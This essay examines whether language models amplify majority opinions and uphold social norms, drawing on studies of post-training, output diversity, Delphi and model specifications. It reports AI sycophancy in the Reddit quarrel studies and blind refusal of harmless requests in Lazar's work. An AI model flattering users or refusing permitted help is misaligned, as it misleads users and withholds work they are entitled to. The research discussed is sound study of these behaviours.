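*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same request and the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

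This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but equally correct answers can differ in merit. A clear, well-ordered answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the estimated preference could be sound judgement. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not show how far a view will rise. Most importantly, familiar wording can express an uncommon opinion. A defence of an unpopular custom in well-worn phrases could score as more typical under a base model than an original defence of a popular one.

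Other evidence on preference tuning is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers preserved variety but training on comparisons reduced it. However, Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which the training stage that reduced variety most differed between model families. They also cite a study in which preference tuning made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions.

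Sometimes a model favours an answer that was never common on the web. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can acquire a political leaning in the same way, because post-training data can be much more lopsided than pre-training data.

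### Asking for several answers

If tuning only reweights what the base model learned, minority answers should still be in the model, and a suitable prompt might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for five answers and the probability of each. When they asked a model for a joke about coffee five separate times, it told the same joke each time, because that joke was the most likely single answer. Asking for five jokes at once avoids this repetition because the most likely list contains five different jokes.

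*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times over asking directly, and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Human judges also rated pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their ratings rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for several answers at once. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the diversity score was 30.0 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 58.8 when it was asked for five at once, and 62.5 when it was asked for five with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or slightly worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, coverage was 87.2 percent with probabilities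 and 92.8 percent without them.

Another way to prompt for variety is to have a model think in different languages before it replies. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this led to broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

These results are evidence against the claim that tuning erases minority views, but most users may still not see them. Someone deciding whether to take in an ageing parent usually asks for advice once, and is unlikely to request five recommendations with a probability for each. The minority views are available to people who already suspect that the first answer left something out.

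### An experiment with eleven mixtures

The most direct test of the fourth premise is to vary the mixture of training data and count the model's answers. Nobody has yet done this for opinions in pre-training, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did it for post-training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took questions from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew's surveys, and kept those on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with a high school education or less, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They trained on half of each set, using 25 rewordings of each question, and tested on the other half.

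Each pair of groups had eleven training corpora with the same questions. The share of examples in which the first group's answer was the one to learn ranged from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10 percentage points. Base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were then tuned along several paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Some paths added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer without a separate reward model. Some added group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes eight answers to a question and training favours those that earn more reward than the average of the eight. Only the last stage of a path used an uneven mixture of the two groups' answers, and any earlier stage used a balanced one.

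The agreement score is *n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first group's majority answer, and *n*₂ is the number on which it matches the second group's. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the share of training examples that give the first group's answer. If 70 percent of the examples give the Democrats' answer and the model matches that answer on 85 percent of questions, agreement is 0.85 and amplification is 15 points. A negative score means that the model's answers favor the first group less than the data does, or favor the second group instead.

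The table averages Liu and colleagues' scores over the three models, three pairs of groups, and eight uneven mixtures between 10 and 90 percent. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Tuning path | Questions covered in training | Range across models and groups | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
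| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, all five paths amplified the majority view in the corpus, and 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path had a positive score. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed general material in with the opinions, started from already-tuned models, or changed the random seed.

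On questions outside the training set, the models' answers still moved towards those of the group that dominated the corpus, so a model tuned on partisan answers to some questions became somewhat partisan on others. But the answers shifted less than the mix of groups in the corpus did, and the effect levelled off when a group's share fell below about 30 percent or rose above about 70 percent. Amplification was negative in 43 of the 45 combinations.

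The scoring method accounts for part of the effect on covered questions. It measures agreement using only each model's most likely answer, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero. A model that had learned the 70 to 30 mixture perfectly for every question would therefore give the majority answer nearly every time, and its measured amplification would be almost as high as possible.

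Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. They conclude that picking the most likely answer does not explain it. Their second measure does not fully establish this, because it compares the model with the two groups' real survey answers, which are often close together. If 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it 70 percent, exactly its share in the training data, exceeds the Democrats' figure and receives the highest possible agreement score.

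After SFT on a balanced corpus, the models' confidence was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), so they still gave several options a real chance. After SFT and DPO, it was about 0.7, so the models had become fairly sure of one answer or another even though the examples were split evenly. Much of the amplification after SFT probably comes from picking the most likely answer, whereas DPO changed the probabilities themselves.

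GRPO's low scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the path with the least amplification, in which GRPO follows DPO, also preserved earlier leanings the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model already gives the same answer eight times, the rewards hardly differ and there is little to learn from. In a further test on party questions, they tried to bring 33 models with various leanings back to neutral. With DPO followed by GRPO, 17 stayed on one side whatever mixture the last stage used. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced corpus neutralised all of them.

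Leanings also spread between models. Liu and colleagues had some of their tuned models answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the tuned models' leanings, although the training material contained no requests for opinions.

Training the models to write out their reasoning before choosing made a large difference. Agreement was then almost proportional to the mixture, and amplification became slightly negative for the two paths that ended in DPO. The effect in the temperature table's last column may explain this. There are many ways to begin a line of thought, so the most likely opening does not have to come from the more common side, and it can differ from question to question. Many current models reason before they answer, so this is the most important qualification to the fourth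 premise. However, in this experiment GPT-5.4 had written arguments for both groups' answers, and the examples contained them in the chosen mixture. Developers who train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code do not give a model this balance of arguments.

### Training towards a spread of answers

Training can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues measure sameness by the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same question match. For the original 70-to-30 car-ban mixture, it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the mixture to 84 to 16 and raises the probability to 0.74. Dividing the model's probability by that of the people it should resemble gives 1.27 here, and a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers match each other more often than those people's answers do.

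The researchers tested four small tuned models on questions from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after enough further training on people's answers. On programming problems, some models started with more variety than human programmers and others with less, and training moved both groups towards the human level. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero when a model matches its data exactly, so any excess sameness must disappear as training brings the loss to its minimum.

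A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that a model's opinions match the survey's, because a model that supports the car ban 30 percent of the time has the same collision probability as one that supports it 70 percent of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far a model's answers are from the survey's, option by option. Jo trained a model with a billion parameters to match the percentages in OpinionQA, which reduced the average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Temperature cannot reorder options, so it cannot correct a model that ranks the less popular answer first.

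A version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities as a side effect. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two less drastic methods. One keeps rare but good answers when developers choose which examples to train on, and the other explicitly rewards novelty.

Tuning therefore does not have to amplify the most common view. A developer who wants a 70 to 30 mixture and has data with that mixture can get close to it. But tuning for the single best answer does not aim to preserve the mixture, so more of it will not restore it.

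### Sameness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people would not see much variety in answers even if they used several companies' models. From 26,070 real requests with no single right answer, they chose 100 and had each of more than 70 models answer every one 50 times. They compared answers by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. For 79 percent of requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

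In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers made up 90.2 percent and weaving only 3.3 percent. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

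Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that a similarity of 0.8 looks extreme only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score near 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, whatever they say about it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the unrelated pairs are only a reference for the scale.

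Neither team asked people to write metaphors about time, so it is unclear whether the models amplified the river metaphor. "Time is a river" is an old and common image, and amplification means exceeding its share in human text. If 80 percent of people would also choose a river, the models matched the human share, but if 40 percent would, they doubled it.

### Perspectives missing from generated reviews

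In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared book reviews written by people with reviews of the same books written by five models. They chose 100 books with at least 1,500 reviews each on Goodreads. They sorted the reviews' sentences by subject, then sorted each book's reviews into five types by their mix of subjects. Human reviews set aside for comparison covered 97.6 percent of the types. The models' reviews covered between 28.5 and 43.4 percent with an ordinary prompt, and at most 51.6 percent with any prompt or temperature tested.

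Persona prompting, which tells the model to write as various invented people, increased the range of subjects covered. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 touched on 97.9 percent of the subjects that people had raised, but its reviews still covered only 33.8 percent of the types. The models could produce nearly every remark a human reviewer might make, but they combined those remarks in far fewer ways than people did.

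A "perspective" here is a mix of subjects, so two reviewers who disagree about the same plot twist may count as sharing one. The star ratings are closer to opinions. On ten of the books, people gave an average of 3.52 stars with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.30. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. With personas, its average fell to 3.48, close to the human average, but its standard deviation rose only to 0.70, and harsh and ecstatic readers were still scarce.

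The material for such readers was probably in the training data. Majer and colleagues estimate that DCLM's corpus, which is part of the training data for the OLMo models they tested, contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. But these are under 1 percent of the reviews of the books concerned, and may not be a representative sample. The study therefore shows a loss of variety relative to Goodreads, but not how much of that loss arose after pre-training.

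An example closer to norms lacks the same comparison. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex. Rios-Sialer describes homogenization as a collapse into normativity, a pull towards what is already usual. Most nurses are women, and most love stories are about a man and a woman, so a model that faithfully copied human writing would usually produce the same default. The model amplifies the norm if it departs from that default less often than human writers do.

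### Questions with a right answer

Sameness is sometimes exactly what a user needs. While collecting their open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues also found 8,817 with a single valid answer, about a quarter of the total. If 70 percent of web pages give the correct date of a treaty and 30 percent give a wrong one, a model that copies the mixture misinforms three users in ten, and a model that always gives the commonest answer misinforms nobody. (If the error is the commoner answer, it misinforms everyone.)

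Some evidence for a loss of variety comes from questions that have a true answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research on preference tuning which found that, after tuning, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA drew answers with only one meaning. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, such as health myths, so giving only one answer is appropriate if that answer is true.

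Opinions about a car ban cannot be checked in this way, even if facts about traffic are relevant to them. A program that uses the same low temperature for every request will correct errors in the treaty's date, but it will also leave out the view of the 30 percent who oppose the ban.

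## Stating a norm, following it and judging it

An assistant could give the most common view in every answer without helping to keep a norm in force. The fifth premise is that repeating a view upholds a norm, which would make this impossible. Whether the premise is right depends on what keeps a norm in force and which kinds of answer could contribute to that.

### The two expectations behind a norm

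The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), traces social norms to two expectations. People follow a norm because they expect most others in their group to follow it (an empirical expectation) and because they think most others believe everyone ought to follow it (a normative expectation). If either expectation disappears, many people will stop following the norm.

A diner in an American restaurant tips 20 percent because other diners do and because the server would think badly of anyone who didn't. The diner need not approve of the custom, and might think that restaurants should pay their staff more instead. Even if everyone in the room privately thought so, they could all go on tipping because of what the others seemed to believe.

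Other regular behaviour does not depend on both what others do and a belief that people have a duty to do it. People carry umbrellas in the rain to stay dry, whatever anyone else does. Someone who follows a fashion cares what others wear but need not think that anybody has a duty to wear it. A person who would never torture a cat would presumably refuse even in a town where everybody did it. Telling people what most others do could therefore strengthen a fashion or a tipping norm, but should have little effect on umbrella use or firm moral convictions.

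On this account, an answer helps uphold a norm if it strengthens either of the two expectations in people whose behaviour depends on them. This is an effect on readers, so nobody can establish it by looking at the model's output alone.

### Describing, conforming, recommending and criticising

A model can do at least four things with a norm. The table illustrates them with two imagined assistants, one dealing with tipping today and the other with smoking at work in 1960. Smoking at work was common then, but most people now condemn it.

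| What the assistant does | Tipping in a US restaurant | Smoking in an office in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the norm | "Most diners here leave about 20 percent." | "Most offices let people smoke at their desks." |
| Conforms to it | Adds 20 percent when it pays the user's bill | Puts ashtrays on the table when it plans a meeting |
| Recommends it | "You should leave 20 percent." | "Offer your visitor a cigarette." |
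| Criticises it | "Tips let employers pay too little." | "Your colleagues have to breathe your smoke." |

A survey could show that either description is false, but not that the recommendations are wrong, because the number of people who follow a custom does not settle whether anyone should. The description of offices in 1960 is also still true, while the advice about the cigarette has become bad advice. When Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, called spanking "justifiable", it was recommending the practice. If it had written that most parents of the time considered spanking justifiable, a historian could have checked the statement and used it.

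In everyday language, "It's rude to leave without tipping" can be a report of local opinion, advice or both. Much of what chatbots write about manners is ambiguous in the same way.

A plain description can also influence behaviour. A tourist who reads that most diners leave 20 percent forms an empirical expectation and will probably leave 20 percent. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible than it first looks, because a model can support a norm without telling anyone to follow it. But this happens only if the reader believes the answer and cares what the group does.

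### Why frequent mention is not approval

People tend to write about what is unusual and to complain about what is widespread, so a model trained to predict text probably can't learn what they approve of just from how often they mention something.

Suppose that diners tip at 950 of 1,000 meals. Only 2 percent of those meals lead to a post, for a total of 19 posts. Missing tips annoy the staff, so 60 percent of the other 50 meals lead to a post, for a total of 30. About 61 percent of the posts then describe a missing tip, although only 5 percent of the meals lacked one. Someone who only counted mentions would wrongly conclude that most diners don't tip, while a reader who noticed that all 30 posts about missing tips are complaints would correctly infer that people expect a tip.

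People complain about phones played aloud on trains because the behaviour is common and many passengers hate it. People may also mention a behaviour often because it is rare and shocking, or because it is common and popular. The praise or blame around these mentions helps to distinguish the cases, and a language model learns from it too. It is an incomplete guide, though, since people may condemn in writing what they do themselves.

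### Delphi, a model of a crowd's judgements

Researchers can ask people directly for their judgements instead of inferring approval from mentions in text. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale to build Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Regina Rini, who had compared GPT-3 to the zeitgeist a year earlier, co-wrote the paper.

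Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to predict judgements about situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements drawn from existing datasets. For the largest of these datasets, paid online workers read short accounts of situations, many from Reddit and some from the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

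Delphi's judgements changed with context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), counts an answer as right if at least two of three crowdworkers found it plausible. By that measure, Delphi was right on 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4, neither of which had seen worked examples. A model that always gave the majority's judgement could get full marks on such a test, so the test rewards what the fourth premise calls amplification.

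Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and it classed genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes visitors to Delphi's website who asked about buying Christmas presents for their own children. Delphi rated spending $15 million as okay and $15 billion as wasteful. The website added a disclaimer within days.

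The team tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements, but with only 0.2 percent when the team added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property". The developers take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. If so, a user who wants a judgement but leaves out "should" may get a description instead.

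Delphi also learned the norms of a particular group, because the Norm Bank's judgements came mainly from educated white Americans. Delphi correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### Can a model predict moral judgements without making them?

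Delphi's developers called it descriptive because it was meant to predict people's moral judgements without endorsing them. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that this is impossible, since a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, and a system that produces such judgements is therefore prescriptive, whatever its developers intend.

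Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. At a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth, which anyone could check by weighing the ox. Moral verdicts cannot be checked this way, so their average has no comparable claim to be correct. In parts of Europe, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgements could learn to discriminate. Ethical views change through argument, and people cannot argue with Delphi or vote it out. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They add that no person or organisation takes responsibility for the verdicts, since the workers who supplied the judgements do not control how the model recombines them.

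An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), points out that some of Delphi's verdicts are not moral judgments. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. The soy verdict doesn't express a norm in Bicchieri's sense either, because people with allergies avoid soy whatever anyone expects of them.

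In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has published majority opinions on moral questions since 1981, and that nobody thinks its function is to create norms. They distinguish what is common from what is right, noting that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal but did harm. They add that Delphi is for research and that nobody should take moral advice from it. Jiang and colleagues answer the charge that contradictory judgements cannot produce a coherent ethics by saying that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, though they concede that Delphi does not do this.

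The comparison with a survey is unconvincing because Delphi's output doesn't look like a survey's. A pollster publishes a percentage together with the country and the year. Delphi's output was "It's rude", with no population or percentage, which is how a person would express their own disapproval. If the output had been "About 80 percent of the American crowdworkers would call this rude", readers could have seen that it was a claim about those workers' opinions.

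Talat and colleagues also overreach when they write that such a model "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". The people who passed around Delphi's verdict on $15 billion of Christmas presents were laughing at it, and it is hard to see which norm they reinforced. The survey might well reinforce some norms, because people learn from it what others think. The developers cite Bicchieri's finding that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe that most people avoid it. The dispute depends on whether Delphi changed anyone's expectations, which neither side measured.

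So the fifth premise is not true in every case, but it is plausible in one kind, where a trusted assistant gives many people the same verdict without saying whose verdict it is.

### Assistants and the verdicts of r/AmITheAsshole

Much of Delphi's material came from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and vote on one another's replies. If assistants just repeated the norms of popular text, they should agree with these verdicts fairly often. When they disagreed, they should be harsher than the verdict about as often as they were more lenient.

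In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 4,000 of these posts. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them. The models excused the poster in 42 percent of those cases, averaged over two ways of asking. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The crowd judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

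The table shows results for five of the models when they had to give only a verdict. The last column is calculated from the other two, and its value for the crowd would be 50 percent.

| Model | Excused, of those the crowd blamed | Blamed, of those the crowd excused | Excused, of all posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 65% |
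| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 36% |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% | 60% |

The figure of 42 percent is weak evidence of leniency on its own, because a model that answered at random would excuse half of the people who were blamed. The gap between the two kinds of error does suggest leniency. The share of blamed people whom GPT-4o excused was ten times the share of innocent people whom it condemned. Five of the eight models leaned towards excusing people, while three, including Gemini, leaned towards condemning them.

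Even the lenient verdicts might come partly from copying the subreddit. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found the subreddit excuses posters disproportionately often. They tested equal numbers of posts with each verdict, so a model that had learned the subreddit's usual ratio and relied on it in doubtful cases would look too lenient on their sample.

Their other comparison is better evidence against simple copying. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and compared those answers with the models'. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76 percent of cases, against 22 percent for people. They hedged or softened their language in 87 percent, against 20 percent for people, and accepted the asker's framing of the problem in 90 percent, against 60 percent. A model that copied each kind of advice as often as people give it would not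 differ from them this much.

Post-training probably accounts for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues examined the kind of comparison data that developers use to tune models and found that the preferred answers to personal questions contained more reassurance and more indirect language than the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were no more likely to accept the asker's framing, and the researchers did not test whether raters prefer answers that excuse the asker.

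Although the same models departed from the crowd's norms overall, they also exaggerated one of its biases. When the crowd had found a poster at fault, the models were more likely than average to agree if the poster mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and less likely if the poster mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Cheng and colleagues report that this pattern was already present in the crowd's verdicts and that the models made it stronger.

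Newer models behave similarly. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 posts whose writers the crowd had blamed, and 1,000 pairs that each described a quarrel once as the original poster told it and once from the other party's side. A model that excuses the narrator of both versions is siding with whoever tells the story. DeepSeek excused both narrators in 82.3 percent of pairs through its API, the connection that programmers use, but in 43.0 percent on the public chat website. ChatGPT, by contrast, excused both 24.2 percentage points more often on the website.

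The study cannot show which feature of the websites made the difference, but hidden instructions are an obvious candidate. Different training text is an unlikely cause, because the researchers selected the same model in both places wherever they could. The response a user gets about a quarrel with a flatmate therefore depends partly on product decisions made long after the training text was chosen.

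Neither study shows that assistants are free of social norms. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel usually offers sympathy before criticism, and customer service workers learn not to scold. An assistant that excuses the litterer may be following a norm of supportive talk while failing to apply the norm against littering. The subreddit's norms are also unusual, since its users volunteer to judge strangers, and some critics find them too harsh. The results count against the idea that a model repeats the most popular verdict in its training text, but it may still repeat something else that is common there.

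If users believe the lenient verdicts, a norm would weaken. Cheng's team studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Klem and Peters cite the paper for its finding that models affirmed users' actions 49 to 51 percent more often than people did.

### Norms that developers write

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues add a second system that checks Delphi's crowd-based predictions against ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The combined system looks for the set of judgements with the fewest contradictions, and it condemns genocide even when the genocide is said to serve the greater good. Adding the rules raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on questions designed to mislead Delphi but lowered it by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank, which measures agreement with the crowd.

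Large developers now write down norms for their assistants at much greater length. The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec described in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and means that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. People's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style advice, arguing that capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which explains how its model Claude should act and why.

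Companies did not base these documents on a count of web pages, and some of the norms in them could hardly have come from one. Before 2020, few people had written about how a machine should behave when its user and its maker want different things. The fifth premise depends on whether the documents change what models do, not on whether companies are entitled to settle such questions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on the test but not behaviour in separate audits.

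Training the model to recommend norms to other people made it conform to them, in the sense used in the earlier table. This is some evidence that training on reasons generalizes to new situations better than training on examples of the right answer. However, the evidence comes from one company's experiments, and the most striking result comes from a single test.

Jack Lindsey, a colleague at the same company, is more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because a method can work much better than its rivals and still not change behaviour in most situations. In those situations, a model presumably follows habits from its other training, including whatever it absorbed from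 the web.

### Whether models can question a norm

A model that could only repeat norms would never object to one. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that current models can do considerably more than that. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He thinks the best models already reason about moral cases better than the median person, at least on paper.

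Part of Lazar's evidence comes from a benchmark for which philosophers wrote marking schemes for moral dilemmas. The best models' answers earned only 60 to 70 percent of the marks. Lazar's team suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written marking schemes while the models had only answered the dilemmas. When the team had models write marking schemes too, the score went as high as 89 percent. This shows that models can be good at listing the considerations that bear on a case, but not that they would reject a rule most people accept.

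His team's study of what they call blind refusal comes closer to that. Starting from real requests on web forums, they collected situations in which someone wants help getting round an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule. A gym that accepts cancellations only by fax would be a mild example. They excluded cases in which helping could do harm, and added control cases in which a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at almost the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating but erred towards helping, including with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart noticeably better, but every model sometimes defended a rule with no justification.

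The fifth premise looks strong here, since an assistant that refuses to help someone evade a pointless rule is helping to enforce it. These refusals probably come from post-training rather than popular opinion. Lazar blames the Model Spec for the GPT models' behaviour, but he wrote before the October revision, so his criticism may no longer apply. The refusals contrast oddly with the Reddit studies, in which assistants often excuse a user who has wronged a flatmate.

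Lazar's team also examined whether models' values are coherent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, every version better than the last, and had models choose between each version and unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, compared with 10 percent for a base model, and they were more coherent on topics close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that on topics further from that training, a model reverts to the mix of speakers in its pre-training text. He has not yet tested this, but it would fit Lindsey's warning. Such a model might criticise a norm well on one occasion and defend it on the next.

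Another approach is to ask models which present-day taboos should be reconsidered. In one informal test, three Claude models and two OpenAI models each answered this kind of prompt ten times. The prompt asked for taboos on discussing something, not on doing it, and excluded beliefs that any large group holds. Most of the models often named real taboos, even though their training discourages offensive answers. But a single person scored the answers, the models are now old, and naming a taboo is easier than working out whether it is justified. Some answers may also have come from published lists of dangerous ideas.

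In almost any test of moral criticism, the model may only be repeating criticism from its training text. The web is full of attacks on tipping, for example, so a model that attacks tipping may only be repeating a minority of what it was trained on. To rule this out, researchers would need to find a custom that nobody in the corpus had questioned, and search the corpus to confirm it. A model trained only on old text would suit this test, because its corpus is smaller and later generations have already identified many of the customs that the writers of that text should have questioned.

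## Whether it is wrong to repeat existing norms

The argument's sixth premise is that it is objectionable for language models to uphold existing norms by repeating them. Nobody believes this of every norm. For example, an assistant does nothing wrong by telling a million tourists to queue at bus stops. People who accept the premise usually argue more specifically that existing norms are a poor guide to justice, that machine repetition changes what people write and think, and that a society may then find it hard to change its norms.

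### The status quo as a baseline

Annette Zimmermann made the argument about justice in an essay for the 2020 symposium she wrote with colleagues. OpenAI had prompted GPT-3 with openings such as "She would be described as" and recorded the words it used to describe each sex. From those results, Zimmermann quotes "lazy", "fantastic" and "eccentric" for men, and "bubbly", "naughty" and "petite" for women.

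Zimmermann argues that designers cannot avoid such problems by staying neutral, because they have to settle contested meanings. Someone who builds a program to predict reoffending must decide what counts as "high risk", and that decision affects which groups get the label. Translation is another example. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When Google Translate translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into Turkish and back, it used to return "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

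Zimmermann concludes that people should debate which practices are valuable before automating and so accelerating them. Comparing a model with humans makes sense for judging whether it understands anything, but less sense when the aim is a more just world, because humanity's record is too mixed for the status quo to be automatically "an implicitly desirable baseline". Even a technically perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust society. Zimmermann would rather ask what a tool is for and whether using it shifts or entrenches power.

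This conclusion is weaker than the sixth premise. A person can stop presuming that customs are good without presuming that they are bad, and would still need a reason to reject any particular one. There is no such reason to reject queuing. The translation example doesn't need a theory of justice either, since the program got the sentences wrong. Anyone who departs from the status quo also needs some other standard. Zimmermann recommends public deliberation as a way to find one, but deliberation could end up endorsing most of what people already do. The essay therefore supports a narrower premise, that it is objectionable to uphold unjust norms and that a norm's being common doesn't prove it is just.

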